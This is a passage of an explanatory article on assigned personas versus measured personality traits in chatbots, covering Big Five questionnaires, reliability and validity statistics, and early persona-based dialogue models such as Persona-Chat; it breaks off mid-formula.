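# Assigned personas and measured personality in chatbots

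## Personas, personality traits and how tests measure them

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on large language models, which build a reply by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers often give a chatbot a persona, a description of a character for it to speak as. Researchers give chatbots personality tests, usually questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. The literature on chatbots often uses "personality" for both the persona, which is an instruction, and the test result, which is a measurement.

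A developer can give a chatbot a short profile containing lines such as "I work in an animal shelter" and "I like to remodel homes", and the chatbot will then talk in a way that more or less fits the profile. *Dual Task Framework for Improving Persona-grounded Dialogue Dataset* (2022) reproduces a similar conversation between two people playing assigned characters. One of them, a home remodeller, mentions remodelling when the conversation turns to hobbies, and again when the other asks about playing football. A reader can compare the transcript with the profile to see which of its lines come up.

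The developer could also give the same chatbot a questionnaire. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, did this one statement at a time. Each prompt opened with an instruction to respond in a way that matched a description. One description included the animal-shelter line, along with a taste for mushroom ravioli and a mother who works at a bank. A statement followed, such as "I value cooperation over competition", with a request to rate from 1 to 5 how accurately it "describes you". The average of many such ratings is the score for a trait, say 3.8 out of 5 for agreeableness. The profile doesn't mention cooperation, so nobody can check the rating against it as they could the talk about remodelling. Finding out whether the score measures anything lasting takes some of the methods psychologists have developed for testing people.

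### Persona, profile and personality

In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) introduced Persona-Chat, a dataset of conversations between people playing assigned characters. They wrote that the chatbots of the day lacked "a consistent personality" because they had learned from many different speakers at once. To fix this, they proposed giving a model a "configurable, but persistent persona". They called the written form of this persona a profile, and it consisted of several sentences such as "I am an artist" and "I recently got a cat".

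*A Survey of Personality, Persona, and Profile in Conversational Agents and Chatbots* (Sutcliffe, 2024) collects definitions of the three terms in its title. In psychology, Burger defines personality as consistent patterns of behaviour together with processes inside the individual. In work on chatbots, Lessio and Morris define it as a set of traits that stays stable across situations and time and guides what the agent does. Pradhan and Lazar define a persona as a fictional character that can have a name, an age, a job, "or even a defined backstory and personalities", so a persona can include a personality. A profile is a set of information about a person that can guide a chatbot's responses. Sutcliffe observes that authors often write "personality" in one paragraph and "persona" in the next for the same concept, and treats all three terms as interchangeable.

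That choice is reasonable for a catalogue of systems, since sorting papers by their authors' vocabulary would separate work that belongs together. The drawback is visible in Sutcliffe's table of ways to specify personality, which lists the Big Five, the five broad traits that most personality psychologists work with, alongside attribute-value pairs such as a favourite food and "Fish and Chips". Sutcliffe concedes that such pairs are "getting rather far from the traditional concept of personality". Finding out whether a persona produces a personality requires separate words for the two. A persona is the character a model is supposed to speak as, a profile is the text that describes the character, and a personality is a set of traits that has to be measured.

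Personas differ in content. Many consist of biographical facts. Zhang and colleagues asked online workers to invent a character in five short sentences, and showed them one example: a vegetarian who likes swimming, whose father used to work for Ford, and who has a new job in advertising design. They collected 1,155 characters. Other personas consist of trait adjectives. Sutcliffe mentions short lists researchers made up ("Peaceful", "Fearful", "Erratic") and one existing list of 638 traits. Serapio-García and colleagues used 104 adjectives, with qualifiers of degree, to prompt for each of the Big Five traits at nine levels. A persona can also be a named character, such as Chopin or Freud. The prompt then needs little more than the name, because that person defines the persona. Stock figures from film and television, such as the "Lovable Rogue", fall between a name and a description.

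Biographical facts leave most of a personality unspecified. In *PersonalityChat*, Lotfi, De Bruyn and colleagues (2024) asked two expert annotators to read 100 Persona-Chat profiles and mark each of the Big Five traits as probably high, probably low or "no clues". On average, the annotators found clues to 2.35 of the five traits. Some clues were weak. For example, ChatGPT, which labelled the full set of profiles, guessed that a character who uses tanning beds, loves spending money and diets a lot was high in neuroticism because of the dieting. Lotfi and colleagues then put facts and trait labels into their prompts separately, which is cleaner than most earlier practice.

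A single persona can also mix these forms. One Persona-Chat character plays fantasy video games, has a computer science degree, builds model spaceships and is "very shy". The first three details are biographical, but the fourth nearly restates an item from an extraversion questionnaire. If a chatbot with this persona then took such a test, its answers would partly repeat the researcher's own words. This is one reason to treat a persona as a proxy for a trait and not as a measure of it.

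### Traits, constructs and the Big Five

People can't observe extraversion directly, so they infer it from behaviour. Seeing a colleague talk a great deal at one lunch is weak evidence of it. *An English list of trait words including valence, social desirability, and observability* uses a definition by Roberts and colleagues, which describes traits as relatively enduring patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour that reflect a tendency "to respond in certain ways under certain circumstances". Under this definition, someone who stays silent through a funeral can still be an extravert.

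Psychologists call an unobservable quality of this sort a construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A construct gets its meaning from statements that people with the attribute will, with some probability, act in manner Y in situation X. Cronbach and Meehl use hunger to show how a construct differs from any one indicator of it. A researcher can measure the hours since an animal's last meal, but if "hunger" means the body's need for food, those hours are not an equivalent measure, because they leave out how much energy the animal has spent since eating.

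The Big Five came out of language. Psychologists gathered the adjectives that people use to describe one another, collected ratings of real people on those adjectives, and applied factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which ratings rise and fall together. Those who call someone hard-working tend to call the same person prepared, and seldom messy, so these words belong to one factor. Five factors cover most of the differences:

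- openness: curiosity, creativity and willingness to entertain new ideas
- conscientiousness: self-control, diligence and attention to detail
- extraversion: energy, boldness and sociability
- agreeableness: kindness and willingness to cooperate
- neuroticism: proneness to anxiety, low mood and irritability

Each factor is continuous, so people have more or less of it and do not divide into types. Because the factors summarise how people differ from each other, a score means little until it is compared with other respondents' scores.

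### Scoring a questionnaire

Research on chatbots repeatedly uses two personality questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory (BFI) and the IPIP-NEO. The BFI has 44 short items, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and the University of Wisconsin's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* scoring guide lists eight of them under extraversion. The IPIP-NEO has 300 items, 60 for each trait, drawn from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), an open collection of questionnaire items. Both are self-report questionnaires, in which respondents describe themselves by choosing one of five answers to each item. Under the standard IPIP instructions, respondents describe themselves as they generally are now, not as they wish to be, and in comparison with people of the same sex and roughly the same age. A language model has no sex or age, so this comparison has no clear meaning for it.

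Two items from an IPIP extraversion scale show how the scoring works. Agreeing with "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" indicates more extraversion, so the answers from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate" earn 1 to 5 points. "Don't talk a lot" is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less extraversion, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 6. A respondent who marks the party item "Moderately Accurate" (4 points) and the other "Very Inaccurate" (1, reversed to 5) averages 4.5, a high score. The IPIP's instructions are to add up the points, while Serapio-García and colleagues averaged them, but both methods rank respondents in the same order.

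A respondent who marks "Very Accurate" for every statement scores 5 on the party item and 1 on the reverse-keyed item, for an average of 3, the midpoint. Without the reverse-keyed item, the same respondent would have looked like an extreme extravert. Agreeing with every statement is one form of response bias, a tendency to choose one option or answer towards one end of the scale regardless of content. Balanced keying keeps this bias from being mistaken for a trait.

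### Reliability

A test is reliable to the extent that repeated or parallel measurements with it agree. The most common statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which concerns agreement among the items of one scale:

α = [k / (k − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the item variances) / (variance of the total scores)]

Here k is the number of items, and a variance is the average squared distance of a set of scores from their mean. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others, the variance of the totals is larger than that sum, and alpha rises towards 1.

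Four invented respondents and three extraversion items are enough for an example. The scorer has already reversed the third item.

| Respondent | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 14.5 |

The item variances add up to 5.5, so alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 5.5/14.5), or 0.93. If the scorer had forgotten to reverse the third item, the totals would have been 10, 11, 9 and 6, with a variance of 3.5, and alpha would have been −0.86. A strongly negative alpha usually means that some items correlate negatively with others, as the unreversed item does here.

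The ten-item IPIP extraversion scale that supplied the two items above has an alpha of 0.82. Serapio-García and colleagues call values from 0.70 acceptable, from 0.80 good and from 0.90 excellent, and values below 0.50 unacceptable. Alpha grows with the length of a test, so these labels need some care. If items of equal variance have an average correlation of only 0.1, alpha is 0.47 for eight items, the length of the BFI extraversion scale, and 0.87 for sixty, the length of an IPIP-NEO scale. A high alpha also doesn't prove that a scale measures a single thing. If six items each have a variance of 10 and every pair has a covariance (the degree to which two items vary together) of 3, alpha is 0.72. Alpha is the same if the items form two clusters of three, with covariances of 6 within a cluster and 1 across clusters, even though the scale then mixes two constructs. Respondents' tendency to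 agree with statements regardless of content can also raise alpha when agreement counts in the same direction on every item.

Alpha also depends on variation between respondents, so it cannot be computed from one respondent answering once. To compute it for a single language model, researchers have to create many respondents from that model. Serapio-García and colleagues combined 50 profiles with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the answer scale, which makes 1,250 combinations. Each combination, used with the model, counted as one respondent and received its own score. An alpha from such data shows how well the items agree in ranking those combinations, but not whether the model keeps one personality across them.

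*Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, on a questionnaire for six traits, contrasts internal consistency with retest reliability, the agreement of respondents with themselves on exactly the same items at a later date. For many psychologists the retest figure simply is reliability, and alpha an imperfect substitute for it. *Designing and evaluating tasks to measure individual differences in experimental psychology* gives the plainest argument for collecting it. If people take a test of a supposedly stable trait twice, a week apart, and the two sets of scores correlate at only 0.1, the scores do not reflect a stable trait, and there is no sense in relating them to anything else. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.)

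### Validity

A reliable test may still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the evidence that a test measures the construct it is named after. Cronbach and Meehl developed the idea for cases where no single outcome can settle whether it does. An employer who wants to predict job performance only has to correlate test scores with performance, but a psychologist who believes that a test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence than a correlation with one outcome.

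Cronbach and Meehl give a hypothetical example. Scores on Test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test could equally well be measuring anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. If the test measured ambition, scores should have correlated with class and career aims, so that interpretation is rejected. The anxiety interpretation is kept unless someone proposes a better one.

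Psychologists distinguish several kinds of such evidence. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. For example, respondents who score high on BFI extraversion should also score high on IPIP-NEO extraversion. Discriminant validity is weaker agreement with measures of other constructs, so BFI extraversion should correlate much more strongly with IPIP-NEO extraversion than with IPIP-NEO agreeableness. Criterion validity is a relation to something outside the test that theory connects with the construct. People with high extraversion scores should, for example, start more conversations with strangers.

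For convergent validity, Serapio-García and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.60 between matching scales. For discriminant validity, they required matching scales to correlate more strongly than non-matching ones, by an average of at least 0.40. As the external criterion for extraversion, they used another questionnaire, which measured positive and negative emotion. This is a weaker test than a comparison with behavior, because a respondent can carry the same answering habits from one questionnaire to the next.

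Behaviour and observers' judgements are imperfect standards too. Cronbach and Meehl give an example using the Bender-Gestalt, a drawing test in which counting the dots of one figure is supposed to indicate rigidity. An easy-going patient did not count the dots, but a psychiatrist rated the patient as "rigid", partly for straightening a desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl comment that counting dots may be just as good, or as poor, a sample of rigid behaviour as straightening blotters. People sometimes even come to trust a test more than the standard that first justified it. They initially trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with what felt hot to the touch, but now they trust the thermometer when the two disagree.

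### Four kinds of stability

To call a trait lasting is to expect it to stay put while other things change, and at least four things can change.

| Stability over | What changes | What a stable extravert does |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | The phrasing, keying or order of items, or the answer scale | Agrees with "is talkative" and rejects "Don't talk a lot" |
| Time | The date of the test | Gets a similar score a year later |
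| Situations | The setting, the task or the company | Talks more than most people do, at work as well as at parties |
| Methods of measurement | The source of the evidence | Scores high on a questionnaire, strikes friends as outgoing and starts many conversations |

With people, researchers mostly take internal consistency for granted once a questionnaire has a good alpha, and focus on the other kinds of consistency. *Primary Emotional Systems and Personality* separates stability over time from stability across situations, and reports that many long-running studies have found personality rather stable from early adulthood on. For a chatbot, "over time" can mean later in the same conversation, in a new conversation the next day, or after the maker has replaced the model underlying the product. A result for one of these does not carry over to the others.

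Psychologists long disputed how much traits explain, and some doubted they explained much, because people behave so differently from one hour and situation to the next. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* concludes that both sides were right. The typical person's behaviour varies a great deal, and traits predict it poorly at any given moment, but a person's average behaviour over long periods is highly stable and traits predict it well. The variation can also follow a stable pattern, as when someone is reliably talkative among friends and quiet around superiors. Researchers therefore need many observations from more than one kind of situation, since one observation or conversation is little evidence for or against a trait.

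Stability over methods is the hardest kind to show and is easy to overstate. The BFI and the IPIP-NEO both collect self-reports on a five-point scale, so agreement between them is closer to stability over rewordings than to agreement between a questionnaire and an observer rating or behaviour. One kind of stability also does not guarantee another. A respondent who always ticks the middle box scores exactly 3 on any wording of the test and on any date, but the score does not indicate whether that respondent talks at parties.

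## Why a persona counts as a proxy and not a measure

A proxy is something observable that stands in for a construct without measuring it, as the hours since an animal's last meal stand in for its hunger. The case for treating a persona as a proxy for a trait has five steps:

1. A designer chooses a persona, whereas a researcher infers a trait score from what the model produces.
2. A list of facts about a character does not fix the level of any trait.
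3. A trait instruction states the level that the designer intends, not the level that the model reaches.
4. A questionnaire that repeats the instruction's words mostly checks whether the model took in the instruction.
5. Only agreement across methods and situations would therefore show a trait.

Separate studies support these steps, though most had other aims. Sutcliffe comes close to the conclusion, listing age, gender, speaking style and areas of expertise as information related to personality but "perhaps not personality itself".

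### Inputs and outputs

A persona is an input, whereas a measured trait is a score inferred from the model's responses, and this difference holds even under a modest definition of a trait. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing of language models, uses "construct" to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses, without claiming that a mental state lies behind it. A persona does not meet this definition because it is set before the model responds. If a developer writes "you are extremely talkative" and the chatbot gives one-line replies, the persona is unchanged, but a talkativeness score computed from those replies would be low.

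Developers can also train a persona into a model with example conversations. The examples are still inputs, and only the model's later output can show how much they shaped the model.

### Facts and trait levels

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave models short biographical personas before a Big Five questionnaire. One persona is a vegan with a marketing job who practises yoga daily and meditates a lot. This description fits both a loud person who runs the yoga class and a recluse, so it doesn't establish how extraverted the persona is. Lotfi and colleagues' annotators also had difficulty inferring personality from Persona-Chat profiles.

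The model still has to give a number for every item. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, studied how models do this with attitude questions. They built personas from the recorded attributes of 14,000 people in the European Social Survey and compared the models' answers to 15 questions with each person's own. The profile accounted for 19% of the variance in the people's answers. Measured in the same units, it accounted for 47% with GPT-5-mini and 62% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' answers correlated 0.55 and 0.59 with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile, but only 0.26 and 0.28 with the actual person's answer.

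The models gave the typical answer for a profile, even though real people with that profile give different answers. The questions were about attitudes, not traits, so the figures don't apply to extraversion. If models treat trait items in a similar way, a persona made only of facts will produce definite trait scores, and a researcher could easily think, wrongly, that the facts determined them.

Two studies seem to support treating a persona as a measure of personality. *From Personas to Talks* (2025), on simulated emotional-support conversations, concludes that models "can reliably infer stable traits from personas". One of its personas is a "fearless and highly trained athlete", and "fearless" already names a trait. When a description names no trait, researchers can check the inference only for consistency, not accuracy, because an invented character has no trait level beyond the description.

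In *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026), models wrote life stories from detailed trait profiles, and a scoring procedure then recovered the profiles from the stories. Experiments with masked text suggested that the recovered signal was not just leaked biography or memorised questionnaire items. This is good evidence that trait levels can be recovered from a text if its author starts from them, but the workers who wrote Persona-Chat's five-sentence personas did not start from trait levels.

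### Intended and achieved levels

A designer can avoid the gaps in a biography by naming the trait. Serapio-García and colleagues did this at nine levels, using adjectives such as "silent" and "talkative" with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". The instructions clearly affected the models' scores on the IPIP-NEO. For eleven of the twelve models in this experiment, the intended levels had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80 with those scores.

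However, a rank correlation compares only orderings. A model whose extraversion scores rose steadily from 2.80 to 3.20 over the nine levels would have a rank correlation of 1, even though it was never more than slightly extraverted. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore also compared the median scores at the lowest and highest levels, where the largest possible gap is 4 points, and found that only the larger models separated the two extremes. Scores for conscientiousness and neuroticism also changed somewhat when the prompt targeted other traits. How much the named trait will change, and which other traits will change with it, thus cannot be fully predicted from the wording of an instruction.

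### A worked example: "you are extremely talkative"

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "you are extremely talkative", and the model then rates the statement "I am talkative" 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. To give that answer, it only has to match "talkative" with "talkative" and turn "extremely" into the top of the scale. Someone who had never met Anna could fill in the form for her equally well from a note with the words "Anna is extremely talkative". The 5 is evidence that the prompt affected the answer, since a model that had ignored the prompt might well have answered differently, but it doesn't establish how much the chatbot talks.

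Rewording the statement makes the task harder. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) replaced the BFI's "is talkative" with "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". A model with the talkative prompt could still agree by working out what the word implies. This takes more than copying, but the answer is still only evidence about the meaning of "talkative". To get evidence about behaviour, someone would have to converse with the chatbot with and without the prompt and compare the length of its replies.

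Song and colleagues reworded 84 items in this way, including all 44 of the BFI, and gave both versions to eight models with no assigned persona. An item's trait explained 49% of the variance in item scores on the original BFI and 24% on the reworded one. If items were assigned to traits at random, the figure would be about 9%. Much of the models' consistency therefore seems to depend on recognisable trait words. Some of the fall may instead have occurred because rewording can change what an item measures. Many talkative people stop talking when others do, so the reworded item is more extreme than the original.

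*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) measures word overlap between prompts and tests by dividing the number of content words two texts share by the number of distinct content words in the two combined, so "extremely talkative" and "talkative" would score 0.5. One set of Big Five prompts had a maximum overlap of 0.40 with BFI items, as high as that of a comparison set made from the BFI items themselves. The sentence frame may matter as well. The researchers used prompts about risk-taking, which began "Act as if you're someone who", to find a direction in each model's internal activity, then steered the models along it. The steering changed BFI scores more than scores on the risk questionnaire that supplied the prompts' content. The paper attributes this to the similar opening of the BFI items, "I see myself as someone who", which the risk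 items lack.

Word overlap between prompts and test items doesn't fully explain the effect of personas on scores. Caron and Srivastava (2022), in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, found that correcting for copied answers weakened the effect but didn't remove it. Serapio-García and colleagues included "talkative" among their prompt adjectives but scored the results on the IPIP-NEO, not the BFI, which has an item containing that word. The IPIP-NEO's 60 extraversion items also cover traits such as excitement-seeking, so a model must extend the instruction beyond its wording to score high. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the mechanisms behind instruction-following and language understanding also help models emulate traits. If so, a high score indicates that a model understood the instruction well, which is a real ability but different from a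 lasting tendency to talk.

### What a manipulation check proves

Experimental psychologists use a similar test for a limited purpose. To study how mood affects generosity, a researcher might show half of the participants a sad film and the other half a neutral one, ask everyone how sad they feel, and then record how much each person gives to charity. The question about sadness is a manipulation check. If the group that saw the sad film reports more sadness, the film probably worked as intended. If both groups report the same mood, the researcher can learn little from equal donations, because the film may not have changed anyone's mood. The check can't show that sadness affects generosity or that the participants are sad people.

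In a study of personas, the persona corresponds to the film, and a questionnaire given straight afterwards corresponds to the question about sadness. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), a study of simulated social networks, uses a questionnaire in this way, as a gate for the personalities that its prompts are meant to induce, and claims no more for it than that. The paper warns that a personality that passes the gate may not persist through a long interaction, because scores can change with paraphrase, item order and conversation history.

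The analogy is generous to persona studies in one respect, because a sad film does not tell viewers that they are sad, whereas many trait prompts tell the model what traits it has. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, list "outgoing" and "sociable" among their words for high extraversion and "reserved" among those for low extraversion. They justify the method by citing earlier validation with the BFI-10, a ten-item short form of the BFI, whose two extraversion items are "is outgoing, sociable" and "is reserved". Almost any model that follows instructions will pass such a check, so we learn little from a pass, although we would learn a good deal from a failure.

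### Agreement across methods

If questionnaire answers can follow from the wording of a prompt, evidence for a trait has to include more than questionnaires. *PsyPlay* (2025) makes this argument for role-playing chatbots and scores personality from dialogue instead, on the grounds that a character's answers depend on how it understands the items.

Song and colleagues compared questionnaires with a measure closer to ordinary use. They used 520 possible replies to real requests for help or advice, many of which human ratings had already linked to particular traits or values. For each trait, they calculated the probability each model assigned to the replies. Two versions of the BFI ranked a model's five traits in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.77. The average correlation between the longer version and the reply probabilities was only 0.26. Results for single models ranged from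 −0.50 to 0.90, which is not surprising with only five traits to rank, so the average is more informative than any single result.

They also assigned demographic personas, such as a younger or a university-educated person, and tracked changes in ten personal values. They compared these changes with real differences between groups of people using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.60 on a 40-item values questionnaire but −0.03 for the reply probabilities. The personas did change those probabilities, but not in the way the corresponding groups differ. The replies were fixed in advance, so the test did not measure the model's own conversation, and it covered values rather than the Big Five. Even so, it is direct evidence that a persona's effects can resemble real group differences on a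 questionnaire but not in another test.

Even agreement across methods would not quite settle whether a model has a trait. A model with "you are extremely talkative" at the top of every conversation might rate itself as talkative, write long replies and strike observers as talkative. If a developer deleted that sentence, all three results might disappear. Whether they had shown a trait depends on whether the trait is supposed to belong to the model alone or to the model together with its instructions.

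### Who the respondent is

With a human questionnaire, the person who fills it in is the respondent. With a chatbot there are at least three candidates.

| Respondent | What can change between measurements | What a lasting tendency to talk would look like |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The persona, the prompt and the conversation | Long replies under many different personas |
| The model with a persona | The conversation, the task and the wording of the test | Long replies whenever that persona is in place |
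| A single conversation | The topic and the number of turns so far | Replies as long at turn 50 as at turn 5 |

Sühr and colleagues asked whether to treat GPT-4 as one individual whose answers vary a little or as a population from which each prompt draws a different individual. They found earlier studies that took each approach, and they tried both themselves.

When Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 no persona, the models gave the same answer to most items on every run, even at higher temperature settings, which increase randomness. Cronbach's alpha requires answers to vary, so the variation has to come mostly from the personas. It would therefore be a mistake to quote the resulting alpha as the reliability of the model's own personality.

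If a model with a persona represented a population of people who fit the description, repeated runs should differ about as much as those people do. Suchecki and Florès found that the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among people that the profile left unexplained. On their attitude questions, a model with a persona behaved much more like one respondent than like a population.

Often no single conversation contains the whole test. Serapio-García and colleagues presented every item in a separate prompt, which prevents earlier answers from influencing later ones. A score on the IPIP-NEO therefore combines answers from 300 separate exchanges. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) splits a 68-item Lithuanian survey across separate calls to a model to test whether the model treats the survey as "a coherent measurement instance" or as a series of unrelated questions.

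For most practical purposes, it makes sense to test the model with its persona, since that is what developers release and users talk to. A trait found this way can be real and useful even if it lasts only while the persona is in place. Claims about the underlying model need evidence from tests with many different personas and from tests without one.

### Six characteristics of personality

*LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, March 2026) compared published results on language models with six characteristics that psychologists commonly use to define personality traits.

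| Characteristic | What it requires | Verdict on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Internal factors | Traits lie within the individual | Mixed evidence, and many researchers reject the claim |
| Stability over time | Traits change slowly | Too little evidence, with conflicting results |
| Consistency over situations | A trait persists in different settings | Minimal evidence; scores change with prompts, assigned personalities and conversation partners |
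| Differences between individuals | Individuals have distinct profiles | Limited support; most models share a socially desirable profile |
| Behavioural relevance | Traits influence and predict behaviour | Mixed evidence |
| Descriptive summaries | Trait words describe behaviour usefully | Not met, in theory or in practice |

Zierahn and colleagues conclude that models do not fully meet any of the six, and that personality tests do not measure an equivalent of human personality in them. This is a position paper without new experiments, and the evidence behind its conclusion is stronger on some points than on others. The evidence on stability over time is missing or inconclusive, so better studies could change that result, but there is a good deal of evidence against consistency across situations.

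Some of the verdicts also depend on whether the respondent is the model or a character it plays. Zierahn and colleagues' evidence of inconsistency includes many studies in which models changed their answers to suit an assigned personality. This counts against a fixed personality in the model, but a model is supposed to answer differently when it is given a different persona. They also object that an item such as "I leave my belongings around" can't apply to a language model, but it can apply to a character with a flat and a job. The paper makes a strong case against attributing human traits to models in general, but a weaker one against measuring how well a model portrays a character.

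### Human scales as the yardstick

In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) want language models to portray characters so that the models can stand in for people in social experiments. They state that they are not studying any personality of the model itself. They argue that researchers who want to simulate human personality have to assess the result with the tests they use on people. This is a fair point, because a new scale designed for language models could not show whether a simulated sixty-year-old resembles real ones.

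Bai and colleagues disagree with most critics about how to validate the scores. Researchers commonly use confirmatory factor analysis to test whether the answers group into traits as the questionnaire's design implies. They also use it to test measurement invariance, that is, whether traits relate to answers in the same way in two groups. Sühr and colleagues say invariance must hold before a human test can be used on a model at all, because without it the same score can mean different things. Bai and colleagues reply that human populations often fail these tests too when researchers compare countries. They argue that the field needs a coarser method, because such strict ones would reject today's simulations without showing whether they were improving.

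Bai and colleagues build a simulated population from census statistics. A model expands each statistical outline into a detailed life, then takes a Big Five test as that character. The researchers compare how average scores change with age in the simulated and real populations. They report that more detailed and realistic profiles produced more stable and distinguishable scores, and age curves closer to human ones. They call this relationship a scaling law.

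Their objection to factor analysis is only partly convincing. Cross-cultural researchers kept the invariance requirement even when their data met it poorly. In one study that Bai and colleagues cite, on 12 East Asian and Northern European countries, full invariance was hard to reach, but partial adjustments still allowed meaningful comparisons. Matching age curves are also weaker evidence than they appear. When Song and colleagues gave models the persona of someone aged 20 to 39, the changes on the 40-item values questionnaire closely followed real age differences (cosine similarity 0.95), but the changes in the replies did not (−0.26). For personas aged 80 or over, the similarity was 0.89 on the questionnaire and 0.05 in the replies. A simulated population could therefore reproduce human age differences on a questionnaire without reproducing them elsewhere.

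Suchecki and Florès warn that adding detail to a profile can make a model's answers more predictable without restoring the differences between people who share that profile. Bai and colleagues' results suggest that a fuller profile makes a better proxy. Their position is compatible with calling the persona a proxy, because they supply the profile first and measure personality afterwards.

### Variation as part of a trait

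Another objection is that people do not meet the demand for consistency either. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed studies that compared trait scores with behaviour in particular situations, and found that the correlations seldom exceeded about 0.30, which accounts for 9% of the variance. He argued that people are much less consistent than trait theories implied. If human behaviour varies this much, talking more in one setting than in another hardly shows that a chatbot lacks a trait.

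One reply to Mischel, which Seymour Epstein developed, was that a single act is like a single questionnaire item, too unreliable to show much. Averages do better, and a standard formula shows by how much. If behaviour on any two occasions correlates at r, the reliability of an average over n occasions is:

reliability = n × r / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

When r is 0.30, the reliability is 0.30 for one occasion, 0.81 for an average of ten, and 0.93 for an average of thirty. Mischel's low correlations are therefore compatible with very stable averages.

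In 1995, Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed instead that each person's behaviour varies across situations in a stable pattern, because each person responds to the features of a situation in characteristic ways. In this interactionist view, behaviour comes from the person and the situation together. William Fleeson's Whole Trait Theory combines this view with the argument from averages. As Han and colleagues summarise it, a trait is a distribution of momentary states. An extravert is sometimes quiet but is more outgoing overall than other people, and goals, beliefs and feelings explain the person's state at a given moment.

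Han and colleagues apply the theory to chatbots. They gave models identical personality prompts in settings from small talk to negotiation, and they interpret the differences in expression as adaptation to the setting rather than inconsistency. The theory improves the fifth step of the proxy argument. For a talkative persona, agreement across situations has to mean that the chatbot talks more than others would in the same setting, and that it varies between settings in a consistent pattern. It can't mean identical behaviour, because a chatbot that talked as much when consoling someone as it did at a party would be less like a talkative person.

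Variation across settings doesn't show that a chatbot has a trait, since a chatbot without one would also behave differently from one setting to the next. To test for a trait, a researcher could run the same persona through the same range of settings twice, in new conversations. A trait in Fleeson's sense should produce a similar average and a similar pattern both times, while random variation should produce neither. Even a recurring pattern might come from the settings alone, so the researcher would also need other personas for comparison. Whole Trait Theory also claims that goals and beliefs cause the variation, and Han and colleagues leave open whether a chatbot's adjustments work the same way as a person's.

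## Dialogue studies: keeping to a stated profile

Researchers first built personas into neural chatbots in the mid-2010s, to stop them contradicting themselves. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) includes answers from a model without a persona, trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. It answered "Where do you live now?" with Los Angeles, but gave Madrid when asked about the city and England when asked about the country. It also gave its age as 16 and then as 18. Somebody on Twitter might have given any of these answers, but the model produced the most likely reply to each question, and nothing tied the replies to one person.

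### Speaker embeddings

Li and colleagues' Speaker Model represented each Twitter user with an embedding, a list of numbers, rather than a written description. The model produced a reply one word at a time, combining the user's numbers with the message and the reply so far to predict each word. Training slightly adjusted the user's numbers and the rest of the model after each error in predicting what the user had actually written.

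Users who wrote similar replies ended up with similar numbers, which helped the model fill gaps. If two users both sound British but only one has ever said where they live, the model can answer "in the UK" for the other too.

The training data came from 74,003 users. Adding speaker information lowered the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it chooses between at each step, from 47.2 to 42.2. To test consistency, the researchers wrote 24 pairs of questions whose answers should agree, such as one about the speaker's country and one about the city. Five judges compared the Speaker Model's answers with those of a model that had no speaker information. Excluding ties, they found the Speaker Model more consistent in 56.7% of cases, a modest gain over the 50% that would mean no difference. One simulated user lived in Jakarta but came from England, and had studied both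 business and psychology.

A second version combined the speaker's numbers with the listener's, since people talk differently to different people. On scripts from two television comedies, it did not clearly perform better than the simpler version, perhaps because the dataset was small.

The judges did not know the real Twitter users, so they could only compare a simulated user's answers with each other. They could not check a reply against an embedding, because an embedding contains no sentences.

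### Persona-Chat

Zhang and colleagues made such checks possible by having personas written out as profiles. Online workers wrote the profiles in sentences of at most 15 words, and other workers then rewrote each profile without reusing its main words. For example, "I am very shy" became "I am not a social person". The researchers then paired workers at random, gave each of them an original profile that the partner couldn't see, and asked them to get to know each other. Early participants talked about themselves too much, so the researchers added an instruction to ask questions. They also blocked messages that copied lines from the profile. They collected 10,907 conversations containing 162,064 messages.

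The simplest way to condition a model on a profile was to put the profile's sentences in front of the conversation. The "profile memory network" was more selective. It represented the conversation so far as a vector q and each profile sentence as a vector pᵢ, and computed:

q⁺ = q + Σ sᵢpᵢ

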